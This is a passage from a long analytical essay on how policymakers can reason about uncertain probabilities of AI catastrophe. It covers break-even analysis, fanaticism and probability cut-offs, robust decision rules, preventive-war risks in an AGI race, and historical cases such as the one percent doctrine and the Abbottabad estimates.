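Ignorance also raises Plausibility towards 1. Lohn expects that the figures for AI may be "alarmingly large" and could lead to more aggressive policies. But a high Plausibility may simply mean that nobody has found much evidence against a claim. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.997, which people might easily mistake for a 99.7% chance of disaster. The same triplet gives a Plausibility of 0.999 that there will be no catastrophe, so anyone who publishes one of these numbers should publish both.

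The inputs are still guesses, as Lohn admits. An expert who can't justify a 10% probability of catastrophe may find it just as hard to justify 10% certainty, and has probably had less practice at giving such figures. But it can be easier to judge whether a witness is reliable than whether the accusation is true, and it may likewise be easier to judge whether an AI expert is reliable than whether their claim is true.

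Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Experts could answer both questions in words, without a triplet or a combination rule. An executive who has just called extinction "not zero" would have to say whether there was some evidence for it or only no proof against it.

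### Disasters that nobody has listed

Everyone who rolls the die knows that it will show either a star or a blank, but the most important outcome of AI may be one that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a deeper problem than not knowing the odds. When regulators assess a new drug, they may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly what it costs. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make such harms countable, and nothing similar exists for the most advanced AI.

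A catch-all category such as "any catastrophe" solves part of this problem because it includes disasters that nobody foresaw. But experts can look for evidence only about disasters they have imagined, and governments can prepare only for those. People also tend to assume that the worst future event will resemble the worst past one, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

Their remedy is to imagine disasters systematically. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate how likely and how damaging each one would be. Decision-makers summarise the results, and the process starts again. The process divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round should move some disasters out of the last group.

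American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In 2024 the federal terrorism insurance programme required them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The instructions gave the wind speed and direction and the neighbourhoods the contamination would reach. The estimates had to cover damaged property, interrupted business and the medical costs of workers in the area. Insurers did not have to say how likely the attack was, so *Dark Speculation*, which uses this exercise as a model, asks for considerably more.

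The starting point for the mathematics is a standard insurance formula, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the damage from one of them. In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the expected number of disasters multiplied by the average damage. Suppose a government has listed two AI disasters. One has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, and the other has a 0.1% chance and would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $200 million plus $1 billion, or $1.2 billion a year. Adding a third disaster, with a 0.2% chance and a cost of $2 trillion, raises the total to $5.2 billion. Leaving it off the list therefore lowers the total by $4 billion, while doubling or halving either of the other estimates would change it by at most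 $1 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the writers and the underwriters should work independently. That seems wise, since people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it too convincing. They also want the stories to be rich in detail about causes and about what might limit the damage. Detail helps an underwriter see what would have to go wrong, but each added detail makes a story less probable, even though it often makes the story feel more likely. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the process could also calm people, because an underwriter who examines an alarming scenario step by step may give it a low probability.

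The underwriters would still have no reference class for most of these disasters, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to p(doom) would apply to their figures too. Nobody can tell how many disasters remain unimagined, so nobody could be sure that the total was complete, even with a long list. The method seems best suited to harms that people could survive and insure against, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. Insurers who underestimate the risk of such harms lose money, which gives them a reason to correct their figures. They have no such reason to correct their figures for human extinction, because they would never have to pay a claim for it.

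## How much weight to give an unlikely catastrophe

On 5 October 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify AI's worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered, "I don't know." She added that it did not matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called this "flippant at best".

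Former employees of the companies were more willing to give odds. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI.

Dwyer did more than say the risk is non-zero. She called 1% unacceptable, which put an upper limit on the risk she would tolerate, and she said that companies should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Her refusal to choose between the three percentages is reasonable if all of them lead to the same decision. Whether they do depends on what the council is deciding.

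### The break-even probability

A precaution pays for itself if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. An article on counter-terrorism spending from Nieman Watchdog, a journalism website, calculates the benefit of a security measure by multiplying the probability of a successful attack, the losses from the attack and the reduction in risk. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without the precaution, L the loss, r the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes, and C its cost. The precaution is worth taking if p × r × L is greater than C, or:

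p > C / (r × L)

The break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe above which a policy is worth its cost. Suppose a government is considering mandatory tests of AI models before their release, which would cost $50 billion and remove 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The break-even probability is $50 billion divided by $10 trillion (10% of the damage), or 0.5%. The government should require the tests if the risk is 1% or 20%, but not if it is 0.01%. All the figures have to cover the same period, so a cost over ten years has to be compared with the probability of a catastrophe in those ten years.

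Officials may therefore only need to judge whether p is above or below the break-even level, which can be much easier than estimating it. A traveller can be sure that a suitcase weighs more than 5 kilograms without knowing whether it weighs 15 or 20. Describing the risk as "not zero" doesn't help officials make this judgment, because p could be above zero and still be below the break-even level.

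Sunstein (2024), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends break-even analysis to American agencies that must justify a regulation but cannot quantify its benefits. The research organisation RAND applied it to a rule meant to reduce the risk of terrorism, which covered travel documents at American land borders.

Dwyer's three percentages can lead to different decisions when the precaution is costlier. Suppose that halting the development of more capable AI would cost $7.5 trillion in lost benefits and remove half of the risk. The break-even probability is then 15%, so a halt is worthwhile if the risk is 20%, but not if it is 1% or 10%. A critic could fairly accuse Dwyer of the mistake that *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes if the council were debating a halt, but not if it were debating tests.

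The other numbers in the formula are uncertain too. If the tests removed only 1% of the risk, their break-even probability would be 5%. If restrictions on AI make disaster more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, r is negative and no probability justifies them. The $100 trillion used for L is somewhat less than the world produces in a year, which might suit a disaster that wrecked the economy but is far too low for extinction. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $1 million makes L $8,000 trillion. The break-even probability then falls to about one in 16,000 for the tests and about 0.2% for the halt, and all three of Dwyer's percentages would justify either policy. An official who counts lives this way should also count the patients who would die waiting for medicines that AI could have helped to find.

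Break-even analysis shows whether a precaution is worth its cost, but not whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The tests would reduce a 20% risk to 18%, which Dwyer would presumably still call unacceptable. Her standard was about whether to build the models at all, and it is awkward for her company, because if OpenAI doesn't know whether the risk is 1% or 20%, it can hardly have an extremely strong case that the risk is lower than either. OpenAI could reply that the danger comes from future models, and that it will make the case for each one before training it.

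Dwyer also told the council that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible, according to Dugan, who covered the hearing for the Wall Street Journal. Menin asked the companies about a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Someone can consistently accept small harms and refuse to risk a catastrophe. But unless OpenAI intends to stop whenever any risk remains, it has to tolerate some probability of catastrophe below 1%, and Dwyer did not say what that probability was.

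### When almost any probability is enough

As L grows, the break-even probability approaches zero. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute although he did not know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is more than eight million.

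Gowers's calculation assumes that the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If the mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000, which is still large. We can do the calculation without knowing the level of the risk, but we need an estimate of how much the institute would change it, which may be just as hard to know. Suppose the institute costs $100 million and a government will normally spend $1 million to prevent a death. The institute then has to save 100 lives in expectation, which it would do by lowering the risk by one in 80 million. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show whether a group of mathematicians would have an effect that small.

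The required reduction becomes smaller still if L includes everyone who might be born in the future. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God even if God's existence is improbable, because the possible reward is infinite. They warn that people who treat extinction as an almost limitless loss will always put it ahead of everything else. They add that even a 1% risk to the billions of people now alive would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so it matters a great deal that no tested method produced the 1%.

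Pascal's mugging is a version of the problem without infinity. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes a stranger who asks for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension. If you think the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average. If you think the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more. Treating bigger promises as less believable defeats the stranger's argument only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and it is not obvious why it always should.

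Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high risk of extinction tends to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, q, in every century, and that each century it survives has the value v. The expected value of the future is:

v × (1 − q) / q

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk, so that it falls to 18%, raises that to 4.1. If the risk is 1%, the same precaution raises the expected future from 99 centuries to 99.1. The gain is a tenth of a century in both cases. When the risk is higher, the precaution removes more danger but protects a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel out. So in this model, reducing this century's risk can never be worth more than the value of one century,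 however long the future might be.

The calculation assumes that the danger never goes away. If humanity has to get through one dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, surviving this century is worth far more. Many people who worry about AI see its arrival as such a period, but they need to explain why later centuries would be safer.

### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh any ordinary consideration. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it more exactly as the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, there is some larger benefit that would be better to have at that probability than the guaranteed one.

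In Wilkinson's main example, someone has $2,000 to give to charity. One charity would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other does research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might allow happy minds to exist forever in the distant future. The chance that the donation makes the difference could be one in 10^100, and a donor who maximises expected value should still give the money to the research. Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

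Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is difficult to avoid letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes dominate a decision. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good deal, since the prize is much larger and the odds hardly change. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night.

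You can respond in three ways, none of which Beckstead and Thomas find attractive. You can accept the whole series, which they call reckless and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. You can refuse one of the swaps, which they call timid because it gives up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

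They use a raffle to show where timidity can lead. The raffle starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It is then changed so that a winning ticket usually saves 10,000 people, but 1% of the time saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. The next version usually saves 100,000 and 1% of the time saves 998. After 1,000 such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and a 0.1% chance of winning but saving nobody. A timid person may have to say that this final raffle is no better than the original, even though every change improved it.

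Anyone who justifies timidity by claiming that there is a limit to how good the world can be must accept that the value of rescuing people here depends on how close the universe already is to that limit, and so on how well life went long ago in galaxies we cannot affect. Wilkinson uses ancient Egypt to make a similar objection. He also doubts that anyone should trust their instincts about very small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was one in 100 or one in a million.

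Accepting fanaticism also has serious drawbacks. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that a fanatic should in practice spend all their effort on tiny chances of infinite value, because nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible. Barrett doubts the usual reply to Pascal, that a god who might reward believers is cancelled out by another who might punish them, because it would be suspiciously convenient if such possibilities always cancelled exactly. Beckstead and Thomas add that if a person also weighs moral theories by expected value, merely being unsure whether recklessness is right can make them reckless.

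Beckstead and Thomas also describe the case of losses, which is closer to the debate about AI. A reckless person in this sense would accept many years of suffering for certain to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently more suffering. A government that reasoned this way could impose almost any hardship to make extinction very slightly less likely, even if the risk were already one in a trillion.

### Cut-offs for small probabilities

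A simpler solution is to ignore probabilities below some level. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has revived it. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues that in some situations, people who always maximise expected value will almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door". He would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

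Kosonen describes several cut-offs that people have proposed. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignored that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's figure, and thinks that reasonable people can choose different levels. A reader of Kosonen's interview defended cut-offs by recalling a childhood belief that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. Without a cut-off, the reader would have put a lot of effort into keeping still. Correcting the child's estimate of the probability would also have helped, since that was where the mistake lay.

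Whether an outcome falls below a cut-off depends on how it is described, and enough detail can make almost anything improbable. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, spread evenly over that time, the chance for any particular hour is about one in 880,000. Someone who applied Buffon's or Condorcet's cut-off to each hour separately would ignore every hour, and so the whole risk. Kosonen calls that mad, but finds it hard to see how the simple version of the view avoids it.

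*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) makes a related objection. In a lottery with a million tickets and a million different prizes, every outcome is very unlikely, but it would be silly to treat the lottery as worthless. Supporters of a cut-off need a way to distinguish such a lottery from Pascal's mugging, and some ways of doing so lead back to fanaticism.

American regulators have used cut-offs below which a risk is treated as negligible, such as a one in a million risk of cancer. *Against the de minimis principle* argues that a cut-off can lead people to ignore even a certain death. If a factory will kill one of the million people living near it, nobody's risk is more than one in a million. A cut-off for each person also works badly for extinction, because everyone dies together and even a one in a million risk means 8,000 expected deaths.

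Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved version, called tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the unlikely ones at each end, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of describing outcomes too finely. Kosonen thinks it would not usually lead people to ignore extinction in the near future, however unlikely, provided something even worse is likely enough, which is an uncomfortable condition to rely on. She adds that people who follow the rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

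Another version applies the cut-off to the chance that your own action will make a difference. Kosonen considers this the strongest reason for an individual to ignore existential risks, because one person can hardly affect them. But she objects with the example of an asteroid heading for the Earth and many defence systems that each have a tiny chance of hitting it. Suppose there are 50,000 interceptors, each with a one in 20,000 chance. If all of them launch, the chance that at least one hits the asteroid is about 92%. If every operator applies Buffon's cut-off, nobody launches and the asteroid strikes the Earth.

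Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes small chances in the world from small degrees of belief that come from ignorance. The chance of winning a large lottery is tiny, but people know how the draw works. There is a better case for ignoring Pascal's mugger, because nobody knows how the seventh-dimension magic he claims to have would work. The same defence might apply to someone who gives extinction from AI a one in a billion chance only because they can't rule it out. Supporters of rounding down still have to decide how small a probability must be before it can be ignored.

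### Whether AI is a tiny-probability case

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are far above any of these cut-offs. The commentator Richard Hanania discusses a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. Kosonen cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a hundred years. Even the lowest median from the 2026 expert panel, 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, is eight times Buffon's cut-off.

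A person can reject Pascal's wager and still take AI risk seriously. Supporters of AI regulation do not have to be fanatics, any more than people who buy fire insurance do. Sceptics can reject the estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but the lack of a justification for 10% does not show that the risk is one in a quadrillion. Someone who wants to ignore risks below a certain probability still needs an argument that AI risk is below it.

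A single decision may still change the risk very little. If a city law removed a thousandth of a 5% risk, it would lower the probability of disaster by one in 20,000, which Buffon would ignore but Condorcet would not. Kosonen's asteroid example suggests that New York would be wrong to judge the law on its own, because many small laws could add up to a large reduction. Council members would also need some reason to expect other places to pass similar laws.

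A commenter on Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since either is far too high. This is close to Dwyer's position. It holds for the tests, which have a break-even probability of 0.5%, but not for the halt, whose break-even probability of 15% lies between the two figures. If the loss L were $8,000 trillion instead of $100 trillion, both probabilities would be high enough to justify the halt too. People who agree about the probability can therefore disagree about the policy because they disagree about how much would be lost.

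### Rules that need no probability

Some decision rules are supposed to work when nobody can estimate p. American agencies could use such a rule, because the White House has reviewed major regulations by comparing their costs and benefits since 1981. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls unquantifiable probabilities a major blind spot in this process and notes that decision science has no agreed alternative. The table shows the expected loss in trillions of dollars for the same tests and the same halt, including the cost of each precaution. L is again $100 trillion.

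| Probability of catastrophe | Do nothing | Tests | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 | 8 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.05 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 18.05 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 45.05 | 32.5 |

The maximin rule is to choose the policy with the best worst outcome. If the halt were certain to prevent the catastrophe, its worst outcome would be its cost of $7.5 trillion, compared with $100 trillion for doing nothing. A government following maximin would then halt AI development even if the risk was one in a billion. But in the example, the halt removes only half of the risk, and the tests remove a tenth. The worst outcome under either is still the catastrophe, plus the cost of the precaution, so a government following maximin would do nothing. Most safety measures make the worst outcome less likely but still possible, and under maximin that reduction in risk has no value.

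Supporters can avoid this by assuming the worst probability instead of the worst outcome. If experts agree only that the risk is between 0.01% and 10%, the government uses 10% and chooses the tests. If the range goes up to 20%, it chooses the halt. This is a sensible way to be cautious, but it amounts to break-even analysis with the highest probability in the range, and somebody has to set that probability.

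In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein accepts that maximin is tempting when probabilities are unknown, as they may be for AI. He sees serious problems with it if eliminating the worst case would be very costly or risky, destroy large benefits or possible "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. Testing does fairly well by these standards, though it would delay useful models for a while, and a model that passed might give people false confidence. A halt does badly on all three because it would be expensive, would postpone any medical benefits from AI, and could have unpredictable effects, including on competition between states.

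The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. In the weak version, which governments adopted for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports testing AI models if the tests are cost-effective, but judging whether they are requires at least a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is. In the strong version, nobody may go ahead with a potentially dangerous activity until they have shown that it is safe. Dwyer's rule about training models is a strong version. Followed strictly, it would halt training until somebody could make the extremely strong case it requires. Sunstein has long objected that the strong version rules out every option, because precautions carry risks too. For example, a government could not show that halting AI is safe.

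Analysts who use robust decision making look for policies that do acceptably well across the whole range of plausible futures. They test each policy against many combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. One common measure is regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. For probabilities up to 20%, the largest regret in the table is $2.5 trillion for doing nothing, about $0.5 trillion for the tests, and $7.5 trillion for the halt. The tests are the robust choice because their result is never far from the best available.

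If Coxon is right that loss of control is more likely than not, and it would be this costly, the analysts should include the bottom row. The largest regret for the tests is then about $12.5 trillion, and the halt becomes the most robust policy. Leaving out a future has much the same effect as calling it impossible. The method therefore doesn't remove the disagreement about probability, but it does show which part of it affects the choice.

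It can also lead to better policies, especially ones that change as evidence comes in. Suppose the researcher who puts the risk at 10% thinks a year of tests has a one in six chance of raising that estimate to 50%. A halt is not worth its cost at 10%, but it would be at 50%, when it would reduce the expected loss by $17.5 trillion. A one in six chance of saving that much is worth about $2.9 trillion, nearly 60 times the cost of the tests. This assumes that the catastrophe would not happen during the year and that the government would order the halt if the results were bad.

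### Whether to regulate before the risk is known

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Their example of a burdensome policy is a limit on releasing models that anyone can download, where the burden would fall mainly on the people and companies that use such models. Break-even analysis doesn't account for who bears the burden, so their concern about fairness adds something to it.

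But the requirement that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible is very strict, because it judges every policy by something like the top row of the table, where the tests cost more than they save. A household that followed the same rule would not buy a smoke alarm. The tests could still meet the requirement if they had everyday benefits worth at least $50 billion, for instance from finding security holes or dangerous medical advice. One reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether policies should also have to be helpful on balance if the risk is high. The tests would meet that condition, but at a 50% risk they would leave nine-tenths of the danger in place.

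The law professor Tokson replied to them on the legal website Lawfare in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argues that governments have always had to regulate dangers they could not measure precisely, such as pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. Their principle is that a state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and he thinks this would invalidate a massive share of existing law. He also argues that the estimates have some basis, because people can assess separately whether AI will surpass humans, whether it will be misaligned, and whether a more capable species tends to wipe out others.

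Tokson recommends maximin where a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, and says that regulation is justified if it reduces a "meaningful" one. Both adjectives make his rule depend on probability, which maximin ignores. He can therefore dismiss Pascal's mugger, whose threats are presumably trivial, but he doesn't say how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as nontrivial. He also concedes, sensibly but inconsistently with strict maximin, that regulation might be unjustified if officials judge that its uncertain costs outweigh the harms it would prevent.

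The policies he uses as examples are modest. One is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the most advanced models, which he describes as a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed it later that month. His argument is much stronger for a law like that than for a halt, because the downsides he mentions are larger for a halt and a vague "meaningful risk" leaves more room for error there.

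New York's city council was considering requiring third-party approval of AI systems in the city. Tokson could support the requirement if it made a catastrophe less likely at a reasonable cost. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask whether the approvals would catch enough ordinary faults to be worthwhile whatever the risk of catastrophe. The council could find out by checking a sample of systems already in use, without first answering Menin's question.

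## Risks that depend on what rival governments do

The geopolitical dangers of AI are especially hard to put a number on because a rival government may change its plans when it reads a forecast. The chance that China would attack American data centres depends on how fast American companies build AI, how well they guard it and what Chinese leaders believe about it. The chance of a conflict over the factories that make advanced chips depends partly on policy towards Taiwan. A single probability for either event has to average over everything the governments might do, so it is little help to an official choosing a policy.

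An official choosing between two policies needs conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of an attack under each policy. Suppose the chance of an attack in the next five years is 2% if the United States exchanges safety research with China, and 6% if it announces that it will use AI to gain a permanent military lead. Someone who thought the two policies equally likely would put the risk at 4%. That figure would be wrong under either policy and would not show how much the risk depends on the choice between them.

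These probabilities must also reflect what each policy would cause. Countries that build up their armies may fight more wars than countries that don't, but some armed because they already had dangerous neighbours. So the history of arms races alone can't show how much danger a new one would add.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A preventive attack is a state's attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, could tempt states into a preventive war. Assuming that rapid progress continues, they examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly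 on AGI than to prevent someone else's. "Low" could mean 5% or 0.1%. The comparison is more useful because it gives the leading country a reason to watch its own temptation to attack as well as its rival's.

According to the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, an attack is most likely if leaders think that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect those advantages to come quickly and last. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a dilemma in this finding. He has an obvious reason to tell governments how powerful AI may become, but a government that believes him may be more inclined to attack. He thought most people would find it crazy to withhold this information from policymakers, but that this did not fully resolve the dilemma.

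A little algebra shows what such warnings do to a forecast. Suppose officials privately put the chance of an attack at 20%, and that publishing a figure leads companies to protect their data centres, which lowers the risk by half of whatever figure the officials publish. If they publish 20%, the risk falls to 10% and their forecast is wrong. The only forecast x that remains correct after publication satisfies:

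x = 0.20 − 0.5x

If the risk would be 20% without a published forecast, and publishing one would lower the risk by half of the published figure, the correct forecast would be about 13%. If publication instead frightened the rival and raised the risk by that amount, the correct forecast would be 40%. Officials would have to know how people would react to know which number was right. "Not zero" would be true in either case, but it could cause the same alarm.

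Secrecy was hardly an option once Coxon's post had spread so widely, but the content of a warning may still matter. Governments are most likely to attack when they believe the winner would gain a great deal. A warning that nobody can control advanced AI might make winning less appealing, but it might also persuade a government to attack a project it considered a danger to everyone. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that talk of an "AI arms race" is itself risky, because countries that think they are racing may rush unsafe systems into use.

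Karl Mueller argues that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger of unknown size. He makes this argument in *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which RAND summarises in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. The argument is only about what is possible, and it supports his modest advice that strategists should take the problem seriously.

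Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* even about whether a faster race would make conflict more or less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at one another's abilities, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, but a government racing hard has good reason to hide its abilities.

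### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, two months after the 11 September attacks, CIA director George Tenet briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about a meeting in Afghanistan between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. According to the account that journalist Ron Suskind read aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said the government had to treat even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb "as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that the issue was the response and not the analysis. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind objected that this made "mere suspicion" the standard for action.

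Cheney's reasoning is partly sound, because a nuclear explosion in a city would be so terrible that a 1% chance of one justifies a great deal of effort. But treating 1% as 100% multiplies the expected loss by a hundred. If the explosion would do $1 trillion of damage, removing a 1% risk of it is worth up to $10 billion, not $1 trillion. A government that followed the doctrine could spend far more than the threat justified, or start a war that was more likely than the original threat to cause a catastrophe.

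The doctrine also requires contradictory policies when there is a small chance of disaster on both sides. A government would have to stop developing AI if there were at least a 1% chance that people will lose control of it, and race to develop it if there were at least a 1% chance that China will use it to dominate the United States. Two rivals that both followed the doctrine would be in an even worse position, because each would treat a 1% chance of attack by the other as certain and have a reason to strike first.

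Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) pointed out that the Bush administration had not treated every 1% threat as a certainty, so it must have used some other standard to choose which threats to act on. Carnegie Endowment (2006) described the one percent doctrine as a departure from prevailing norms because it turned a suspicion of hostile intent into a certainty. Calling AI risk non-zero has the same effect if listeners weigh only how bad a disaster would be.

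### Six estimates for one compound

In spring 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send commandos to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%. Most of those present said about 80%, the CIA's Michael Morell said 60%, and a few said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on 50/50.

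Friedman and Zeckhauser think the analysts should have combined their estimates before giving them to the president. They compare the problem to choosing between two urns that look the same. In one urn, 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other, 80% are. Someone who picks an urn at random has a 60% chance of drawing a red marble. An analyst who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should therefore say 60%, and one who finds the higher estimate twice as believable as the lower should say 67%.

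The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, weighted equally, is 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the lowest estimate because it came from a "Red Team", whose job was to argue against the evidence. The 95% came from the CIA team leader, who may have been too attached to the team's own work, so there is reason to discount it too. Friedman said in a 2014 interview for WUSF that Obama, by choosing 50/50, had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

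Obama may just have been cautious. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, recalls that a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran may be why President Jimmy Carter did not win a second term. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that leaders should worry about such failures, but say the worry belongs in the assessment of the outcomes. A president who dreads raiding the wrong house should count that as a heavy loss and leave the probability at 69%. Similarly, an adviser who thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction should not raise the figure to 10% to reflect how terrible extinction would be. The government will multiply the probability by the harm, so raising the figure would count the severity twice.

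An average can also mislead if the advisers have different evidence, and this can happen with AI experts too. In an example from the paper, two analysts both start by putting the chance of a war at 5%. One learns that a country is secretly importing weapons and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns that its air force is holding unannounced exercises and raises it to 40%. Someone with both pieces of news should be more worried than either analyst.

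Defenders of imprecise probability would object to reducing every range to a single number. Friedman and Zeckhauser would reply that the president has to act on some probability anyway, and that analysts can separately report its "responsiveness" to new information, which is much like the resilience Lewis recommends. Suppose analysts estimate a 70% chance that bin Laden is there. If they have exhausted their sources, another month might move the estimate only to 60% or 80%. Waiting is worth much more if a search under way has a 35% chance of proving that he is there and a 15% chance of proving that he isn't.

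Waiting also gave bin Laden time to notice that the Americans were watching and leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat this as a separate matter, because his departure would change the facts and not just the estimate. Between rival governments, it is harder to separate changes in the facts from changes in the estimate. American spies could find out how advanced a Chinese AI project was, but if China caught them, its leaders might conclude that an attack was coming and speed up the project.

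### Racing or holding back

The two sides in the dispute over AI strategy fear different disasters. Coxon and Hubinger fear that AI will kill everyone. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win at AI, according to The Indian Express, though he thought it was ahead of China "by a pretty good period". Both disasters have a probability above zero, so saying that one has a non-zero risk is no reason to prioritize preventing it over the other.

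In a simple comparison, each policy risks one disaster. Racing leads to a loss of control with probability a, and restraint leads to China gaining a decisive lead with probability b. The losses from these disasters are L1 and L2, respectively.

| Policy | Disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Race | People lose control of AI | a × L1 |
| Restraint | The United States falls behind China | b × L2 |

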